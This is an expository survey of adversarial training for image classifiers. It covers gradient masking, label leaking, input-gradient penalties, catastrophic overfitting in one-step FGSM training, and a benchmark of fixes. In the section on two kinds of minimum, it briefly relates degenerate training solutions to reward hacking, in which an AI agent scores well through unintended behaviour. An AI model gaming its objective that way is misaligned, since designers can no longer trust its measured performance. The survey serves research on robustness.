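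Another sign is that some early defenders did better on attacked images than on clean ones. In the 2017 version at budget 0.3, defender 1 had an error of 1.2% on clean digits and 0.4% on attack 1. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) calls this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and the change is so regular that a classifier can learn to infer the label from it. The paper therefore recommends against measuring robustness with attacks that use the true label. Hamm and Mehra knew of the problem but used true labels for simplicity. The linear classifier in the previous section also learned from information the attacker had put into the data.

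But masking cannot explain the whole improvement. Attack 1 doesn't use defender 80's gradients, so misleading gradients cannot weaken it. The fall in error from over 80% to about a third is real progress against that attack, but it is little evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack. In the 2017 version, a newly trained attack network with the same budget of 0.3 raised defender 80's error rate to 91.1%.

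### The same game on color photographs

Digits are also an unusually easy case. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel either ink or no ink. Brightness thresholds like those Mądry and colleagues found can therefore remove many small changes, but this doesn't work for color photographs.

Hamm and Mehra repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where retrained defenders hardly became vulnerable to earlier attacks again. The 2018 revision used 40 rounds and budgets from 0.05 to 0.08. At the smallest budget, error on attack 1 fell slightly with each defender, from 42.5% for defender 1 to 42.2% for defender 2 and 37.0% for defender 40. The undefended network's error was 76.6% on attack 1 and about 22% on clean images.

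But at that budget, defender 40 had an error of 58.8% on a new attack against itself, slightly more than defender 1's 53.3%. Forty rounds of retraining had reduced its error on old attacks without making it more resistant to new ones. At the largest budget, 0.08, the error on new attacks fell from 53.3% to 33.8%, but the classifier's error on attack 1 was then 42.2%, so masking is again a possibility.

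The 2017 version used larger budgets on CIFAR-10, with mixed results. At a budget of 0.1, the error on attack 1 rose from 44.1% for defender 1 to 63.3% for defender 2, so the old weakness partly returned. At 0.2, the error fell slightly, from 58.9% to 57.9%. The sharp reversal on digits therefore doesn't always happen when neural networks are retrained in rounds, and these experiments don't show which feature of the data or the budget causes it.

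### Anticipating the attack

Hamm and Mehra's proposed remedy is to let the defender take the attacker's reply into account, as the substituted objective did for the linear classifier. Suppose the attacker adds a multiple η of the loss gradient to the input:

$$z = x + \eta\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The attacked input z depends on θ, because the gradient does. A change in the parameters therefore affects the loss in two ways: directly, and by changing the attack. The chain rule adds the two effects:

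$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial z}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. The second looks expensive, since it contains a matrix of mixed second derivatives, but it is also the gradient of a simple quantity, half of η times the squared length of ∂L/∂z. The defender can therefore hold the attacked input fixed and minimize

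$$L(\theta, z, y) + \frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\frac{\partial L(\theta,z,y)}{\partial z}\right\|_2^2$$

with standard software. The penalty discourages the loss from changing steeply with the input, which leaves a gradient-based attacker less to exploit. (The match is exact if all the derivatives are taken at the same point. The attack starts from x and ends at z, so for a curved loss it is an approximation that works best when η is small.)

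A linear classifier with hinge loss shows the two terms clearly. For a point in class +1 with positive loss, the input gradient is −w, so the attack moves x to x − ηw and the loss becomes 1 − w·x + η‖w‖². The derivative of that loss with respect to w is −x + 2ηw. A defender that treats the attack as fixed computes −x + ηw, which includes only half of the attack's contribution. The gradient of the penalty (η/2)‖w‖² adds the missing ηw.

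Penalties of this kind are much older than adversarial training. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the idea to Drucker and Le Cun's 1992 "double backpropagation", a method intended to improve performance on new data. Hamm and Mehra add a derivation of the penalty from the attacker's reply.

That derivation has a gap because it uses the raw gradient step, while the experiments use FGSM. A raw step grows longer as the gradient grows, so the defender can shrink the attack by flattening the loss. FGSM uses the full budget however small the gradient is. Its sign function is flat almost everywhere, so the second term of the chain rule vanishes.

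The extra term is also unnecessary against an ideal attacker. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) proved a result much like Danskin's theorem, which shows that if the attack is a true maximum, the second term drops out almost everywhere. The penalty could still help in practice because FGSM rarely finds the true maximum for a neural network, but the chain rule above doesn't justify using the penalty with FGSM.

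For a sign attack, a first-order approximation suggests penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of its squared length, because moving each pixel by ε in the harmful direction raises the loss by about ε times that sum. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found an excellent match between training on sign attacks and training with this penalty, but also reported that the choice of norm made little difference. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) squares the sum when defending against attacks with a per-pixel budget, and replaces double backpropagation with a finite-difference estimate that takes less compute.

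Researchers disagree about how well such penalties protect against stronger attacks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* reports that the penalties also work against iterative attacks, and concludes that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) argues that neither input-gradient penalties nor FGSM training protects sufficiently against iterative attacks.

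### Training with and without the penalty

Hamm and Mehra trained two classifiers under the same conditions, one with the penalty and one without it. In both runs they recomputed the attack after every gradient step, as Huang and colleagues had done. The table gives each classifier's largest error on the listed FGSM attacks, which include early and late attacks from the 80 rounds and a new attack against the classifier itself.

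| Version | Budget | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.2 | 8.5% | 15.7% |
| 2018 | 0.3 | 14.4% | 13.0% |
| 2017 | 0.3 | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| 2017 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| 2017 | 0.5 | 36.5% | 43.2% |
| 2017 | 0.6 | 46.5% | 48.8% |

The penalty helped in five of the six comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. On CIFAR-10 in the revision, it lowered the largest error by 0.2 to 2.1 points at three budgets and raised it by 1.7 points at the fourth. A small average benefit seems likely, but each entry appears to come from a single training run, and results at the same budget differ between the two versions of the paper by more than that benefit.

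Recomputing the attack at every step made a much larger difference. At budget 0.3 in the revision, defender 80 had an error of 35.2% on attack 1, while the classifier trained this way without the penalty never exceeded 13.0% on any listed attack. Training that classifier also took a small fraction of the computing time. This agrees with the linear case, where small steps against fresh attacks removed most of the harm caused by full retraining.

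Neither change made the classifier robust in general. In the 2017 version, a new attack network at budget 0.3 gave the classifier trained with the penalty an error rate of 99.9%, higher than defender 80's. The penalty had made the classifier less sensitive to FGSM, but other inputs within the same budget still caused errors.

Others have tried to make the defender anticipate the attacker by using attacks whose reaction to changes in the model can be differentiated. Goodfellow and colleagues tried small rotations and scaled gradients, but these regularized the network less well than FGSM did, perhaps because they were easier to resist. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) differentiates through several steps of the attacker's search, but it aims to improve generalization in language tasks and deliberately keeps the attacker weak.

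The best robustness results come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*. They write out the same total derivative and replace the sign step with a smooth attack, so the second term no longer vanishes. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.2%, compared with 41.9% for a standard one-step method. At 16/255 it was 18.8%, compared with 12.5%. Each pass through the data took 61 seconds, compared with 23 for the one-step method.

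Some of that gain is possible without anticipating the attacker. A rival method, which keeps the sign step and penalizes variation in the gradient's direction near each image, reached 43.2% and 18.0%. Zhang and colleagues changed both the attack and the derivative, so their comparison with the standard method doesn't isolate the value of anticipation.

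## Gradient masking after training against a one-step attack

Hamm and Mehra's digit classifiers learned to resist FGSM but not a new attack network. This may be because FGSM follows the gradient of the defender's own loss, so training can lower that loss by making FGSM worse at finding harmful inputs, even though those inputs still exist. Training then produces gradient masking rather than a cycle.

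### Two kinds of minimum

Training against FGSM minimizes the average loss at a single altered point per image, x_FGSM, instead of the worst loss within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a flexible enough network can do this in two very different ways. It may be robust, so that

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

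Or harmful inputs may exist that FGSM fails to find:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

A model with no harmful inputs and a model whose harmful inputs the one-step attack fails to find can both be global minima of the one-step objective. Tramèr and colleagues call the second minimum "degenerate" and relate it to reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on its stated objective through behavior its designers did not intend.

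A single pixel is enough to show the problem. Suppose the pixel is at its minimum value, so an attacker can only brighten it, by an amount d between 0 and ε. Let the loss be

$$0.1 + 12\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big(1-\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

For the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, the values are as follows.

| Brightening d | Loss | Probability of the correct class |
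|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| ε/4 | 2.35 | 10% |
| ε/2 | 3.1 | 5% |
| 3ε/4 | 2.35 | 10% |
| ε | 0.1 | 90% |

The slope at d = 0 is positive, so FGSM correctly computes that brightening the pixel raises the loss. It then takes the full step, passes over the peak and lands at d = ε, where the loss is 0.1 again. PGD with steps of ε/4 would stop at the peak, at the midpoint, because the slope there is zero.

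A second, robust classifier has a loss of 0.1 at every permitted value of d. Its losses on clean and FGSM inputs are identical to the first classifier's, so the training objective has the same value for both, even though the first fails at the midpoint.

A random start would not expose the weakness if the attack still took a full-size step. From below the midpoint, the step overshoots the peak and is clipped to ε, while from above it the slope is negative and the pixel ends at 0. The loss is 0.1 at either end. Halving the step works much better, since FGSM then lands exactly on the peak. But a defender trained only against half-size steps could learn a loss curve that is low at the midpoint and high somewhere else.

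### Evidence from ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this failure in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network, an Inception v3 from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had seemed robust to one-step attacks. They trained another, an Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. The attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, with a budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images.

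| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

After adversarial training, Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images altered with its own gradient, compared with 22.0% of clean ones. Images altered to fool a different network, Inception v4, caused more errors. This is the same sign of masking as in the digit experiments, and it means the low error rate in the first row overstates how well the defense worked. The undefended network made more errors on images altered with its own gradient than on those altered to fool Inception v4.

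The random-step attack uses half its perturbation budget to move each pixel up or down at random, then recomputes the gradient and uses the other half to follow it. Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, it did better than an attack that took two gradient steps, so a random first step was more useful than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

Training also made one-step attacks computed on the defended model weaker against other networks. Inception v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% on attacks computed on the adversarially trained version. If the defender had merely learned to recognize strong attacks, the images should have fooled other networks as often as before.

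In direct measurements on the ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. On the version trained against the one-step attack, it reached 7%, because the gradient pointed in a less useful direction. A flat loss surface cannot explain the drop, since the average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

Adding the random step to training does not necessarily remove the degenerate minimum. On MNIST digits, Tramèr and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) against the random-step attack. It correctly classified more than 90% of images from that attack but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. The network had adapted to the new attack much as other networks adapt to plain FGSM.

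### Attacks from frozen networks

The degenerate minimum depends on the defender's influence over the attack. Ensemble adversarial training reduces that influence by taking some attacks from other networks, which are already trained and stay fixed. The defender can learn to classify these attacks correctly but cannot make them weaker. The attacks remain useful because images that fool one network often fool another.

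For each batch, the program randomly picks the current defender or one of the frozen networks, computes a one-step attack on it, and replaces half the images with attacked versions. Tramèr and colleagues tested the trained defender with 20 attacks computed on networks not used in training. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of these attacks.

| Network and training | Clean images | Own one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
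|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Resistance to transferred attacks improved by about seven percentage points, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Adding a third frozen network hardly helped and meant that fewer training attacks were computed on the defender itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the defender and that the variety of attacks adds little.

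The gradients also became more informative. On the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, the one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the loss an iterative attack found, close to the 19% for the undefended network. But reducing the masking did not make the networks robust to an attacker with access to the gradients. Under iterative and random-step attacks, their error rates were about the same as those of the network trained only on its own attacks, which had a 64.8% error rate under the random-step attack on Inception v3.

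In a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS, outsiders could attack the Inception ResNet v2. The network finished first among 70 defenses in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy on a deliberately easy set of images. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so later attackers could use its gradients. One entrant randomly altered images before passing them to the network, and this combined defense kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including those that targeted the published network. The overall winner used denoising instead and fell to 11.8% accuracy under its worst attack. The 53.6% result does not show how the published network would have fared alone.

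In game terms, the frozen networks are opponents with a fixed strategy, so they cannot draw the defender into a cycle, but they also provide no training against an attacker that adapts. The theoretical guarantee in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* has the same limit, since it covers future transferred attacks only if they are not much stronger on average than those used in training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

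One-step training became popular again in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter found that starting FGSM from a large random perturbation could produce fairly robust networks with much less computation than PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, credit Wong and colleagues with also showing that a network trained with FGSM can lose its robustness within a single epoch, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, describe accuracy under PGD falling to 0% while accuracy under FGSM rises to 100%.

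The random start does not reliably prevent this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that randomness helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. The one-pixel example fits their argument, because a shorter step finds the peak and a random start with a full step does not.

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the budget, but a collapsed network's loss is far from linear, even along the direction FGSM follows. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested such a network with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy remained high at a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, giving a curve with the same shape as the one-pixel curve. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network resists perturbations of the size used in training but fails on smaller ones.

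The bend in the loss can also serve as an alarm. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient at the point where the attack computes its step with the gradient at the altered image. If the loss is linear, the two point the same way and their cosine similarity is 1. In the one-pixel example they point in opposite directions and it is −1. For a short step of size α, the lost similarity is approximately

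$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_{\perp g}\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\|g\|}$$

where g is the gradient, v is the attack's direction, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and h⊥g is the part of h at right angles to g. Ordinary training already computes almost everything this measure needs, so it adds very little work. In one CIFAR-10 run it began to fall at batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825.

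SORA, the training method from Teymourian and colleagues, uses a similar measure to choose the step size. It keeps a running estimate of how well the two gradients agree, shortens the maximum step when agreement falls, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum. The defender therefore cannot rely on the loss being low at one particular distance. They report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse across datasets and network designs with the same settings.

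### Networks that collapse and recover

Most studies measure accuracy once per epoch, which can hide changes within an epoch. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) measured it every ten batches near the end of two 30-epoch CIFAR-10 runs that used FGSM with a random start. In one run, robustness collapsed at around epoch 26 and did not recover. The other run seemed stable from epoch to epoch, but the more frequent measurements showed that its robustness had also collapsed, then recovered within a few batches.

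Li and colleagues therefore argue that the random start works by helping networks recover lost robustness. When the gradient at the original image misleads the attack, a random starting point may happen to give a useful direction, and training on the resulting image then restores some robustness. This recovery eventually fails. When they used a longer training schedule with 25 random seeds, every run collapsed by epoch 70.

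One experiment tested this idea by removing the random start and using PGD training to recover from collapses. The program checked PGD accuracy on held-out images every 20 batches. If accuracy had dropped suddenly, it trained the network briefly against PGD, then returned to plain FGSM. The network collapsed and recovered several times but remained robust overall. Putting the random start back made the collapses much rarer.

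The recoveries were real, since immediately after one of them the network had 40.2% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack and 38.7% under a different kind of attack. With both the random start and the PGD bursts, final accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 48.4%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary fast training and 51.7% for full PGD training. The run took 28 minutes, while full PGD training took 166.

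This repeated loss and recovery is the closest one-step training comes to a cycle. A masked network makes FGSM fail, training against a better attack makes the network robust again, and further FGSM training can bring back the masking. But the timing is irregular, and in the burst experiment the researchers caused each recovery by changing the attack. Li and colleagues' accuracy curves also cannot show whether the same weaknesses return in the same order. Testing that would require a cross-play table of networks saved at several collapses.

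The speed of recovery suggests that a collapsed network differs from one that has never been robust. A few batches of PGD training could not bring an ordinary network to 40% robust accuracy, so the collapsed network must retain much of what it had learned.

### What happens to the weights

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Over one epoch, accuracy under PGD-10 (PGD with ten steps) fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training.

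Pan then repeated the training and saved copies every 25 or 100 batches. Most of the fall took only 75 batches. Between two copies saved 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Someone tracking only clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy would have missed the drop, because both looked good.

Accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack was also misleading, rising to 86% after the collapse even though the ten-step attack defeated the network. Using more than one gradient step is therefore not enough to rule out masking.

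Pan compared the direction of the training attack with that of a PGD attack on the same images. Their cosine similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped, giving a brief warning. An epoch in these runs has about 380 batches, so checking once per epoch can easily miss this warning. Pan's measure gave a longer warning than Teymourian and colleagues' but requires running PGD. The two studies used different training runs, so the lengths of warning are not directly comparable.

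About 16% of the images that the network initially classified correctly under attack became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The correct class tended to have only a small initial lead on these images, and they became vulnerable in a similar order in a separately trained network.

Alongside the current weights w, Pan saved their exponential moving average, w̄. After each batch, the program keeps 99.95% of the old average and adds 0.05% of the current weights, so the average mostly reflects the last 2,000 batches or so. The result is a single network with blended weights, which is different from choosing at random among past networks. Throughout the collapse, this averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. (It first needed fresh statistics for its normalization layers, without which it performed at chance level.)

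Pan next moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w-\bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths that ended at a collapsed network, however, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Training therefore has almost no gradient that would push the weights back. It is also not clearly drawn to the collapsed network, whose training loss was no better.

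Pan concludes from this that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, and that averaging cancels much of the drift. The first claim has good support. The second is less certain, because an average over several epochs would outlast a sudden collapse even if the drift never canceled. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs that Pan examined, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and never collapsed in the other seven. But Pan defines a collapse as a drop of more than 30 points in one epoch, so a slow decline in the averaged network would not count.

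To counter the collapse, Pan's program resets the weights to their average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. With plain FGSM this failed, because the average itself gradually lost robustness. With no limit on resets, the program made 68 in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, so random wandering cannot be the whole explanation in the case where Pan measured the collapse most closely.

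The reset worked on a different training method that keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. In one run, the result depended heavily on when the reset happened. A threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later and led to 7.9%. Four successful runs are too few to show that the reset eliminates collapse, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

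### Competing explanations

Pan describes how the weights move but not what the network has learned to do. Several other explanations start from the pattern that FGSM adds to an image. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that the network embeds information about itself in the perturbation and classifies the image using that information instead of the image's real content. This resembles the label leaking in the digit experiments.

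Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, develop this into a comparison with backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, or trigger, to training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever it appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network learns a weak trigger for each class from the FGSM perturbations and processes these triggers along a partly separate pathway.

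They tested this by tracking the average perturbation for each class and adding a term that rewarded perturbations for differing from it. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10 without the term and 34.0% with it. This supports the idea of class-wide triggers, but the term also makes the attacks more varied, which could help even if no trigger existed. The idea is harder to reconcile with another of their results, that the perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse and overlapped almost completely afterward. Any trigger must therefore be a small part of the whole perturbation.

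Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks had some weights unusually far from their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs, while a standard penalty on large weights did not. Training every layer of a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch restored stable adversarial training, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to come back.

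*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) instead emphasizes features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help a network rule out classes that lack them, but they also raise the score of a wrong class that shares them, which training eventually penalizes. Wei and colleagues measure the similarity between the features a network uses for different classes. In ordinary PGD training, this similarity score fell from 25.6 at the most robust point to 9.0 at the end, as robust accuracy declined from 47.8% to 42.5%. In one-step training, it fell to 2.1 after the collapse.

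Several of these accounts could be true together. The table lists a prediction for each that would help separate them.

| Account | What goes wrong | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon overfitting (Teymourian and colleagues) | The loss bends between the clean image and the end of a fixed step | Shorter steps in the same direction cause errors that the full step does not |
| Backdoor (Zhao and colleagues) | The network reads the class from a pattern in the perturbation | Adding one class's average perturbation to other images moves predictions toward that class |
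| Shared features (Wei and colleagues) | The network stops using features common to several classes | Labels that preserve these features prevent or delay the collapse |
| Weight drift (Pan) | Weights move in directions that hardly affect the training loss | The damage is spread widely, and restoring a small part of the network does not repair it |

Teymourian and colleagues directly observed the failure at shorter steps, so it is well supported. It would not follow from a class trigger without a further assumption. A half-strength trigger should help the network less than a full one, but there is no obvious reason it would make the network perform worse than on the clean image.

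Pan's experiments provide some evidence against a backdoor confined to a few places. Restoring the 20% or so of the network's weight blocks that had changed most to their earlier values raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, far short of the original 40.9%. But Zhao and colleagues' outliers are individual weights, which could be scattered across every block, so restoring only those weights would be a better test. The two studies also used different budgets and attacks.

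Shared features seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues' theory predicts that softened labels, which give some probability to the other classes, help preserve shared features. Pan trained with strongly softened labels, and plain FGSM training still collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. Wei and colleagues' theory also does not explain why FGSM accuracy should rise during the collapse. The drop in their score may be partly a consequence of the collapse, since they compute it on attacked images that the collapsed network can no longer classify.

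### Which fixes hold up

Papers proposing fixes often use different networks and training schedules, which makes their results hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than 20 methods under the same conditions for 100 epochs with a budget of 8/255. The table shows a selection of these methods, with the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs. The times are for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

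| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% | 19.8 ± 0.2% | 117 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% | 14.9 ± 3.8% | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 21.4 ± 2.2% | 16.3 ± 0.7% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 24.9 ± 0.5% | 18.8 ± 0.1% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% | 17.9 ± 0.2% | 94 |
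| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 ± 0.1% | 26.3 ± 0.2% | 19.6 ± 0.1% | 44 |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 26.6 ± 0.1% | 19.9 ± 0.1% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 14.4 ± 3.3% | 10.2 ± 0.4% | 49 |
| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 21.2 ± 2.4% | 18.8 ± 0.2% | 49 |

The results of FGSM-RS, the random-start method from Wong, Rice and Kolter, vary a lot from run to run. N-FGSM draws the random start from a range wider than the perturbation budget and adjusts the step to match. It takes no longer than FGSM-RS and does better on all three datasets.

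The most reliable methods are FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information gathered in earlier ones, and LIET, which removes label information during training. Both perform nearly as well as PGD training with averaged weights and take less than half the time. LIET's success is consistent with explanations in which the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation, but doesn't favor any one of them. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent replication would be useful.

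Penalties that work on one dataset can fail on another. NuAT, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, is the best of these one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Pan traced a similar failure to the strength of the penalty. With weaker settings for the two harder datasets, Pan's method, which includes the reset, reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet under the benchmark's protocol. The reset never triggered in the final runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so it did not contribute to those results.

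ELLE encourages the loss to be locally linear. Networks trained with it averaged 32.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The same networks averaged 47.2% under a 50-step PGD attack, so even a fairly long PGD attack missed much of the failure that AutoAttack found.

The benchmark's scores can also miss a collapse in robustness. Pan and Yao used averaged weights and kept the version of each network that did best against PGD-10 on held-out images. This is a sensible way to choose a network for use, and it explains how plain FGSM can score 37.3% even though Pan saw it lose nearly all its robustness under the same training settings. A good score means that the network was robust at some point in training, but not necessarily that it would have stayed robust.

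The size of the budget also matters. Zhao and colleagues tested GradAlign, which penalizes gradients that point in different directions at nearby inputs, on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the benchmark's budget. Training collapsed in all three runs. The best saved network had 17.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the final one had 0%. NuAT stayed stable at that budget and finished with 18.1%.

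## Classifiers trained jointly with an attack network

Unlike FGSM and PGD, an attack network keeps its own parameters from batch to batch, and training adjusts them alongside the classifier's.

If the classifier has parameters θ and the attack network G has parameters φ, both train on the same quantity:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\, G_\phi(x),\; y)\big]$$

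The outputs of G lie between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than the budget ε. For each batch, the program moves φ slightly up the gradient of the loss and θ slightly down it.

The attack network is a weaker opponent than the ideal attacker in Mądry and colleagues' objective, because one set of parameters has to produce the attacks for all images:

$$\max_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\varepsilon G_\phi(x), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

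A classifier could reach an exact equilibrium with its attack network and still fail against PGD.

The attack network can also lag behind the classifier, which then trains on outdated attacks, as in Balcan and colleagues' linear game.

### The comparison with GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains two networks against each other. Its generator turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. GANs are notoriously hard to train. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) trace part of this difficulty to ordinary gradient steps, which can oscillate in a two-player game even when the gradients contain no random noise.

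The attack network corresponds to a GAN's generator and the classifier to its discriminator, but the aims differ. When GAN training succeeds, the discriminator does no better than chance against the generator, and users can then discard it. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, want to keep both networks, and the best outcome for the defender is a classifier that labels every attacked image correctly. Success is also harder to recognize than with a GAN, whose images anyone can inspect, because an attack network's failure is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

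An attack network also has a narrower task than a GAN's generator. It adds a small change to a real image, so it doesn't have to learn what images look like. Its loss is exactly the negative of the classifier's, whereas many GANs give the two networks different losses so that the generator has stronger gradients early in training.

Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, combined adversarial training with GAN training. Their discriminator is trained on both generated images and real images altered by PGD. The method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the generator is removed, and to a GAN if PGD is removed. They argue that a GAN with a fragile discriminator may never converge, because the generator can always find another small pattern that fools it. In their experiments, adding the PGD attack made GAN training converge three to seven times faster.

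### Rotation in the game f(x, y) = xy

The simplest game in which gradient steps go in circles has one number per side. The defender picks x to make xy small, and the attacker picks y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. (Matching pennies has the same form. If the defender shows heads with probability p and the attacker with probability q, the defender's expected loss is xy with x = 1 − 2p and y = 2q − 1.)

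Suppose play starts at x = 1 and y = 0. The attacker's gradient is x, so y rises. The defender's gradient is y, so x starts to fall once y is positive. y is still large when x reaches zero, so x falls below zero. The attacker's gradient is then negative, so y starts to fall, and the pair circles the equilibrium.

If both sides compute their gradients at the same point and then move together with step size h, the new squared distance from the equilibrium is

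$$(x-hy)^2+(y+hx)^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The pair therefore spirals outward at any step size. With h = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps, and after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times its starting value.

The growth is hard to see when the step is very small. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, illustrate this game with a step of 0.0001 and describe the path as a circle. By the formula above, it is a spiral whose radius grows by about 0.03% per lap.

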